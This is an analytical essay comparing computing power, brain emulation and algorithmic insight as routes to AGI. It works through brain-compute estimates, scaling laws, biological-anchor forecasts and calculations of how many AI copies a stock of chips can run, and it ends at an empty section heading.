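# What Will Shape Artificial General Intelligence in Practice: Computing Power, Brain Emulation or Algorithms

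## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do nearly all the mental work that people can do. Some forecasters expect it to come from cheap and plentiful computing power, some from copying a human brain into software, and some from new ideas about how a learning system should work. They have argued mostly about when AGI will arrive, but they also picture different machines. Anyone who has to employ an AGI, compete with one or write laws for one will care what kind of machine it is at least as much as when it arrives.

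The definition above is loose and close to that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) is stricter and requires an AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results, and gave AI systems the same kinds of test. The OpenAI models they tested, GPT-4 and GPT-5, did well on knowledge but poorly on basic abilities such as storing new long-term memories.

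Both definitions have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not very general, and that the phrase "cognitive task" leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a machine passes if it performs only when a person prompts it. A machine that waits for instructions might therefore earn the same score as one that runs an office unattended. The loose definition is good enough for comparing rival routes to AGI because it specifies only what the machine can do.

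### When it comes and what it is like

People who forecast when AGI will arrive often deliberately leave open what form it will take. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote in a 2016 study of AI timelines that it cared mostly about "what machines can do, not how they do it". It reasoned, sensibly, that economic incentives push towards a capability more strongly than towards any particular way of supplying it, so the capability is easier to predict. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, centred its estimate on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but calls that date no longer plausible, and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A twenty-year change in the forecast does not show what an AGI will cost to run or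 whether it will think like a person.

AGI could arrive years before most people can afford it, as a toy model by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed him, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), on how tightly AI progress follows computing power. In the model Moravec gave in reply, a workstation costs $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs a million times its power, and the cost of computing halves every year. An ordinary workstation can then run AGI in year 20. If a funder instead dismisses nearly all the researchers and gives the last ten a $10 million supercomputer each, the hardware is sufficient in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. Even if they did, he added, few jobs would be worth $10 million a year to automate, and most people would wait several more years for an AGI they could afford.

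### Seven properties

Price is one of seven properties that together make up the practical character of an AGI.

- Price is what the machine's work costs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, say when a machine's "brain" cost about $1,000.
- Speed is how fast the machine thinks compared with a person. At fifty times human speed, a year of legal drafting takes about a week.
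- The number of copies is how many can work at once. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, imagines training one software worker for a job and copying it a million times, which would do to wages what no single brilliant machine could.
- Ownership is who can have one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from a research institute, puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If an AGI needs a site like that, a few companies and governments will own all of them, and if it runs on a home computer almost anybody can.
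- Suddenness is how much warning people get. Over thirty years workers retire and schools change what they teach, and over one year neither happens.
- The way of learning covers how the machine acquires a skill and whether it can pass the skill on. Kurzweil, in *the law of accelerating returns*, notes that he cannot download his French into another person, while one computer can hand a trained skill to billions of others.
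- Likeness to humans concerns motives and mistakes. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, a copied human brain would bring safeguards such as compassion with it, and a machine based only loosely on the brain would not.

The seven are not independent. With a fixed stock of chips, an AGI that is cheaper to run can run in more copies, and an owner can often trade copies for speed. But the seven can still vary separately. For example, a very human-like AGI might be cheap or prohibitively expensive to run.

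### Three positions

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were early proponents of the view that computing power is the deciding factor. Moravec called it "the pacing factor for AI" and expected cheap machines to have hardware equal to a human brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. On this view, programs improve roughly as fast as researchers get better machines to try them on. Scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the computing used to train it, later supported this idea.

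Others expect the first AGI to be a copy of a particular person. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if this worked before anyone had built human-level AI by other means. He foresaw a sharp transition in which uploads could be copied quickly and cheaply, and wages would fall while total wealth rose.

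The third position is that algorithmic insight, meaning new knowledge of how to build a mind, will be the deciding factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, defended it in a 2008 debate with Hanson. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. In his view, programmers who have insights into intelligence may gain a sudden lead over those who lack them. The idea is older than the debate. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already good enough and only the theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a recent version of the idea, in which AI systems improve AI software quickly while the chips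 stay the same.

### Units of computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its reference, has a nominal top rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work.

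The early forecasters used units other than FLOP/s. Kurzweil counted "calculations per second". He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for a human brain. Moravec counted millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, which is 200 times less than Kurzweil's figure. Neither unit converts exactly into FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper in 1998, warned that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of chip, so these numbers are good to an order of magnitude at best.

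A language model today is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer has the model predict the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this trillions of times. Later stages of training reward good answers instead of correct predictions, but they adjust the same parameters. Inference means running the finished model to produce tokens for a user, normally without changing its parameters.

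Engineers estimate the cost of each with a rule of thumb. For a model with *N* parameters and a training text of *D* tokens:

- training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP;
- inference takes about 2 × *N* FLOP for each token.

Inference needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training takes three times as much computing per token because the computer must also work out how each parameter should change. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* counts only those parameters. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training and 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for each token of output. The computing used to train it could therefore produce 30 trillion tokens of output, though long inputs and idle chips make the real figure smaller.

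Moravec expected this imbalance in 1998. He predicted that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fit in a robot, would do the learning once, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many modest machines. The imbalance affects several of the seven properties. Training costs fall on the developer, so they limit who can build a model. Inference costs recur with every hour of work, so they affect the price of that work. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only 49% a year since 2023. Training bills have therefore grown about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips make a model of fixed size cheaper to run, but rising training costs mean that fewer organisations can afford to train the next one.

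### Marr's three levels

The other two positions depend on how much a builder has to understand. In his book *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of any information-processing system covers three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. In a cash register, one of his examples, the problem is addition. The procedure might be to add digits from the right and carry, or a different one for binary numbers. The machinery might be gears or transistors. Someone could know every gear and still not know what procedure the machine follows, but a builder who knows the procedure can implement it with other parts.

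Emulation copies the brain's machinery to obtain its procedure without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish functional understanding (why a piece of the brain's cortex is organised as it is) from detail knowledge (what that organisation is and how it responds to signals). They hypothesise that a complete database of details, plus the local rules by which brain states change, would be enough for emulation. Scientists might then run a working mind without knowing how its parts produce intelligence. They add that an emulator's builders need some functional understanding to know which details matter and to test the result, but need not copy everything. Software that imitates an old computer, for example, reproduces what its processor and memory do without simulating the electric currents. Copying the brain in finer detail requires more computing power but less understanding.

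Moravec's estimate is at the level of procedure, although he derived it from nerve tissue. His 100 million MIPS, divided among 100 billion neurons, is 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he conceded is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Somebody has to find those programs, so his figure doesn't show how much computing power an emulation would need.

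An insight theorist starts from the problem and looks for a better procedure than the brain's. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that one must exist. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on short chains of steps and an enormous number of neurons working in parallel. A chip can run a billion steps one after another, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one far more easily than the reverse. Yudkowsky concludes that a designer who really understood cognition could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He is very confident of this, perhaps more than a general argument without a working design can justify.

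Language models fit Marr's scheme oddly. Their engineers choose the problem (predicting the next token) and know the machinery completely, but the procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer. In that respect, a trained model is more like a brain emulation than like the hand-written programs of McCarthy's day.

### How the factors combine

Hardly any of these writers relied on one factor alone. Kurzweil calls brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the missing software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which partly aligns him with the emulation view. He goes further in his 2005 book and calls the software "even more critical", according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Hanson objected to Moravec that many branches of AI seemed to lack knowledge rather than processing speed, and Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would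 appear if a few researchers received a vast amount of computing power overnight.

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue states the dependence most exactly. The date of AGI depends on the computing power available, on what people know about cognition, and on a function, almost entirely unknown, that links the two by giving the computing power required at each level of knowledge. If *C*(*t*) is the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) the state of knowledge, and *R* the unknown function, then AGI becomes possible once

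*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Yudkowsky used this to attack forecasts of dates, but it also shows why we can infer so little about AGI's character from the date it arrives. Two worlds could both reach AGI in 2035. In the first, researchers understand little and succeed by using the largest data centre on Earth. Their AGI is expensive, exists in a handful of copies, and belongs to whoever owns the data centre. In the second, researchers understand a great deal and need only a rack of chips, so copies are cheap from the first day and hard to restrict to a few owners.

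The useful question is therefore which factor determines which property. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treated more computing power, faster computers and better cognitive algorithms as separate investments, which yield larger brains, faster brains and better mind designs respectively. Different factors can also determine different properties of a single machine. A brain emulation's motives and habits of error would come from the person scanned, while the cost of an hour of its work would depend on the chips it ran on and how much detail its builders had to copy.

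## The argument that computing power decides

The case for computing power rests on three claims. The first is that the brain computes at some finite rate. The second is that computers get cheaper every year and will reach that rate at a price many people can afford. The third is that general learning methods will then turn this computing power into ability, without anyone having to work out how a mind functions. The first two claims have held up fairly well. Most of the dispute is about the third, because if it is false, computing power is only a precondition for AGI.

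### How fast the brain computes

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job looked simple enough to compare with a robot's vision program. About a million nerve fibres leave it. He took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer doing the retina's work would need

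1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated computing rate by 100,000 gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the brain, which is Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS.

Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate for the brain. An ordinary computer would have needed 3 million MIPS to examine moves as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

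*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a more thorough attempt, for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals therefore cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, modeling the whole brain takes between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required.

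Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus is missing and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain suggests 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. But the networks may use more computation than the task needs, and Carlsmith treats them only as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

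All these numbers are estimates of how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a new one but not the fewest it could be built with. He also sets aside memory, which can run out before computing power does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths that his brain simulation needed, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

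By 2020 a single Nvidia V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could do up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The H100's nominal rate is ten times higher and equals Carlsmith's central estimate. Even allowing for the difference in units, the hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. But Carlsmith qualifies every figure he gives with the condition "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

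### From computing to ability

Moravec used the history of his own field as evidence that software follows hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because funders cut budgets and a growing number of research groups shared what was left. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Programs that read printed letters relied on hand-built detectors for parts of each letter at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unfamiliar typestyles from examples.

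The timing fits Moravec's view, though it can't prove it. Researchers in the 1990s also had thirty more years of ideas than their predecessors.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes), gave the argument its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He holds that general methods which exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He argues that computing power looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what experts know. But computing becomes far cheaper over a longer period, and programs that rely heavily on expert knowledge are poorly suited to using the extra power. He identifies search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as the two methods that can use more computing power without apparent limit.

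Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed much more computation, and the statistical models won. In Go, researchers spent years trying to use special knowledge of the game to avoid search. The programs that finally succeeded combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

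Sutton's examples owe more to human knowledge and invention than he suggests. Deep Blue is his first example of brute force, but according to Moravec it also had a large library of openings and endgames, and grandmasters had helped tune how it scored positions. People also had to invent the statistical speech models and the self-play methods before more computing power could improve them. Sutton's essay is good advice on which algorithms to look for, but it leaves open how hard they are to find, which is what believers in algorithmic insight and Moravec disagree about.

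Many engineers cite the essay in support of ever-larger language models, but Sutton himself is doubtful. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he grants that language models use massive computation but says they also put in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them. Patel replied that a language model might be the best starting point for such learning, and that models trained by reward had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice they got stuck in it. Two people who accept the essay's lesson can therefore still disagree about whether machines will learn mainly before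 release or throughout their working lives.

A 2022 model called cumulative optimization power makes the boldest claim. It treats the ability of a brain or a neural network as proportional to

*P* = *C* × *T*,

where *C* is the number of operations in each cycle of computation and *T* is the number of cycles over the whole of learning. *P* is thus the total computing that goes into learning, for an animal as for a machine. The model's table gives a honey bee about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, a raven 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, OpenAI's GPT-3 language model 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> and a human 10<sup>25</sup>. The ranking looks sensible, but only because of a condition in the small print: the architecture and the learning method must already be flexible and efficient. The same table has a row for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, whose computers had performed 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations and learned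 nothing at all. Animals cause trouble too. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human. The model's defence is that whales mature faster and have less to learn from in the open ocean, which is possible, but it brings in factors besides computing.

### What a scaling law predicts

Since 2020 the argument has had a formula behind it. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected its advice on how to divide a computing budget in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their form is now standard:

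*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>, with *C* = 6*ND*.

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative of its natural logarithm. *L* is the average.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text completely.
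- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, as before.
- *A* and *a* describe the error due to the model's limited size: *A* sets how large it is, and *a* how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for the error due to limited training text.
- *C* is the training computation in FLOP.

Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained roughly *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Its loss under the formula is 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times as much computing and have a loss of 1.81. That hundredfold increase would halve the avoidable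 part of the loss, which is everything above *E*, from 0.25 to 0.12.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing, *C*, between model size, *N*, and training text, *D*. The loss is lowest when *N* is proportional to *C*<sup>*b*/(*a*+*b*)</sup> and *D* is proportional to *C*<sup>*a*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>. With these constants, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 2.8 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much text.

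Developers now use scaling laws mainly for planning. They fit a curve to small training runs and extrapolate it to choose the settings for a large one that is too expensive to repeat. They also deliberately train smaller models on far more text than is optimal under these laws, because smaller models cost less to run. The laws cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training by reward needs separate curves, as does the computing a model uses to work through a problem before it answers.

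The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but a loss of 1.81 doesn't show what an employer or a legislator wants to know, such as whether the model can draft a contract, whether it will keep learning after release or what it will try to do. The law's constants also apply to only one model design and one body of text, and a better algorithm changes them. In terms of Yudkowsky's inequality, the curve shows how far additional computing power lowers the loss when knowledge stays fixed, but it doesn't mark the point at which AGI begins.

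### Measuring against a human lifetime

Cotra tried to supply that mark with biological anchors. According to Epoch AI's summary, the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck and estimates how much of it training a transformative AI would take. Each anchor is a guess at that amount based on biology. One is the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Several others assume a neural network that runs at about the brain's rate, and they differ in whether the network must work on a task for seconds, hours or years before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

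The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which asks how much computing a brain does while it grows up. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at Carlsmith's central rate the answer is

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

In 2019 that much computing would have cost about $10 million. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is twenty times the lifetime figure and twice the cumulative optimization power model's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> for a human. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person does. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that it was poor at storing new memories, which every child can do, so matching a human lifetime's computing did not by itself produce a system that learns like a human.

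A defender of the anchor can reply that Carlsmith's range is wide, though this reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than GPT-4's training used. But Epoch AI reports that training computation grows fivefold a year, which comes to about 10,000-fold since 2020. GPT-3 took somewhat more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that year, so the largest runs should now be somewhere near 10<sup>27</sup>. Developers still normally stop adjusting a model's parameters when training ends. Only someone who puts the brain's rate far above Carlsmith's main range can still call the comparison premature.

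*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an essay that disputes Cotra's treatment of the bare figure, reports that she multiplied it by an allowance for inefficiency centred on 1,000, which raises it to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Even then she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons for the allowance was that many models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Another was that human technologies typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. If her factor is about right, the largest training runs are only now reaching the required level, and GPT-4's shortcomings are no surprise.

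The essay answers that the factor might be well below one for brain-inspired AI. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of the computing power needed to imitate neurons on silicon chips, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Engineers who understood the brain's learning method would also not need to imitate neurons. Suppose thirty neurons in a ring produce a steady rhythm. A simulation has to track every neuron and connection, while a programmer who knows the ring's purpose can write a sine function in one line.

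This reply depends on the essay's stated assumptions that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks and that nobody has found it yet. If both are true, training might cost less than $10 million on existing hardware, a situation forecasters call a hardware overhang. But then the missing algorithm, rather than computing power, would determine when AGI arrives and what it is like.

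### Yudkowsky's objection and the record since

Yudkowsky thought the whole method unsound. He argued that the amount of computing a brain uses doesn't indicate how much a machine that works differently will need, and that averaging several bad estimates doesn't produce a good one. He also doubted that anyone could express the progress of ideas as a steady reduction in the computing needed. *Bio Anchors*, an essay on his dispute with Cotra, relays a challenge to play Go at a professional level using only 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Cotra had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, which compounds to roughly fourteenfold over a decade. On that assumption, the challenge should have been feasible. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks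 with many layers, and a modest increase in computing power would not have made up for what they didn't know.

The challenge does real damage to the idea of a smooth discount, but less to a modest use of the anchors. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms its author had heard but defends the method as a way to set limits on the date.

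*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes that by 2026 no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and that the scaling laws had mostly held. The nearest candidate dates from 2024, when developers found that models did better if they spent more computing on each answer. The essay argues that this change is too small to upset forecasts that span many powers of ten, but Yudkowsky's defenders think it is exactly what he meant. They note that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times its predecessor's. The defenders have a point about training computation, the quantity Cotra tracked. But spending more computing on each answer still turns computing into ability, so it hardly counts against Moravec or Sutton.

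Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared her assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with data and projections from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on what companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. They expected effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the real figure at 10.7. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

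With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 as the date for AGI. The retrospective counts this in the method's favour because it matches current opinion, but agreement among forecasters doesn't show that the date is right. Crox's breakdown is more informative. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth, a factor of 3.6 came from more computing and a factor of 3.0 from better use of it, so a forecaster who had counted only chips and spending would have missed nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

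## How computing power sets the price, speed and number of AI workers

The first AGI will need chips to run, whatever mix of chips and algorithms produces it. Once it works, its owner will no longer have to guess how computing power turns into ability. The owner can calculate the number of copies, their speed and the cost of an hour's work mostly from the size of the program and the number of chips.

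### From chips to workers

At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a copy that writes *r* tokens per second with *N* active parameters (the ones it uses on each token) needs 2 × *N* × *r* FLOP/s, and

copies = (chips × usable FLOP/s per chip) / (2 × *N* × *r*).

The usable rate is far below the nominal one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their nominal rate when they run models. For an H100, with its nominal 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, 10<sup>14</sup> is a fair round figure. Take a million H100-equivalents and a model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second:

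(10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup>) / (2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 50) = 10<sup>20</sup> / 10<sup>13</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>.

This fleet can run ten million copies at once.

The same figures give a rough hourly cost for each copy. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $1.14 an hour. Each H100-equivalent runs ten copies, so one copy costs about 11 cents an hour before electricity, staff and profit.

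Larger models and longer thinking increase the computing power each worker needs. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and a model that writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token it delivers must produce 500 tokens to deliver 50. The table shows how many workers the same million H100-equivalents can run if each worker delivers 50 finished tokens per second.

| Model and thinking time | FLOP/s per worker | Workers | Capital cost per hour |
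|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, no private working | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 million | $0.11 |
| Ten times as many parameters | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 million | $1.10 |
| Ten times as many parameters, ten times as many tokens | 10<sup>15</sup> | 100,000 | $11 |
| Ten times as many parameters, a hundred times as many tokens | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10,000 | $110 |

In practice, the owner of a model that thinks at length would run more copies than this, and each would finish its work more slowly, but the total work done would be the same.

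A worker in the third row uses 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Some forecasters have estimated the number of future AI workers by dividing the available computing power by that rate. Epoch AI points out that this gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's chips in 2025. Its own estimate, based on the tokens that GPT-5 uses, is 7 million. If the first AGI is about as large as today's language models and thinks no longer than they do, there could be far more copies than the comparison with the brain implies. The number of brain emulations can be calculated the same way, using the computing power each emulation needs in place of 2 × *N* × *r*.

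One copy of an AI model may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is eight per second. A copy writing 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day. That equals the daily thinking of 18 people if a model's token is worth as much as a human's, but it may be worth much less. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, a copy does the daily work of between half a person and five people.

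Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million workers for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how much human thinking a token replaces. The estimate also covers only tasks that the models can already do. Epoch AI's *Publications* list includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its office. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

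### Why one copy cannot run arbitrarily fast

In the formula, halving the number of copies doubles the speed of each. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, uses this kind of trade-off. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. In theory, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed, but real chips allow this trade-off only within limits.

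A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic when only one copy is running. Operators therefore run many copies in a batch, so that the chips fetch each parameter once and apply it to the next token of every copy.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how much batching helps when Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many copies share the reading. Each copy also has a cache, a stored record of the text it has processed so far, which the chips must read at every step. At about 8,500 tokens of text, this adds about half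 a microsecond per copy. Adding a copy therefore takes very little extra time until the batch reaches about 870. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, and another copy slows all the others without increasing the rack's total output.

An owner who wants the fastest possible copy can keep the batch small, but the cost of the whole rack is then spread over only a few copies. Splitting the model among more chips shortens the time spent fetching data but increases communication between the chips. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs, it found a delay of about 5 milliseconds at every step regardless of batch size, from causes such as this communication. That delay alone limits a copy to 200 steps per second. Operators can partly get around the limit by using a small, fast model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them in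 a single step. This roughly triples the output, to perhaps 600 tokens per second, or about 70 times the pace of human thought. AI 2027's copies think at 500 words per second, which is slightly more than 600 tokens, and the forecast relies on chips designed specially for inference.

Memory also limits the number of copies, especially if each has to handle a lot of text at once. Lengthening inputs from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts the most efficient batch from about 870 copies to 130. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second per copy, that is enough for 400 million copies with short inputs or 10 million with long ones. If an AGI had to remember a month's work on a building project,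 the number of copies would be nearer the lower figure, unless someone found a more efficient way to store memories.

Because of this, newer estimates start from memory rather than FLOP/s. A report in Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI* finds that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents (AI systems that do tasks on their own) running frontier models at the same time. The same memory could support billions of agents running efficient open models. Chip designers are also improving the hardware needed to run agents. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

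Running more copies makes up for limited speed only when the work can be divided. Ten million copies can review ten million contracts in an afternoon, but they may not finish one long proof much sooner than a single copy, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

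### Longer training or longer thinking

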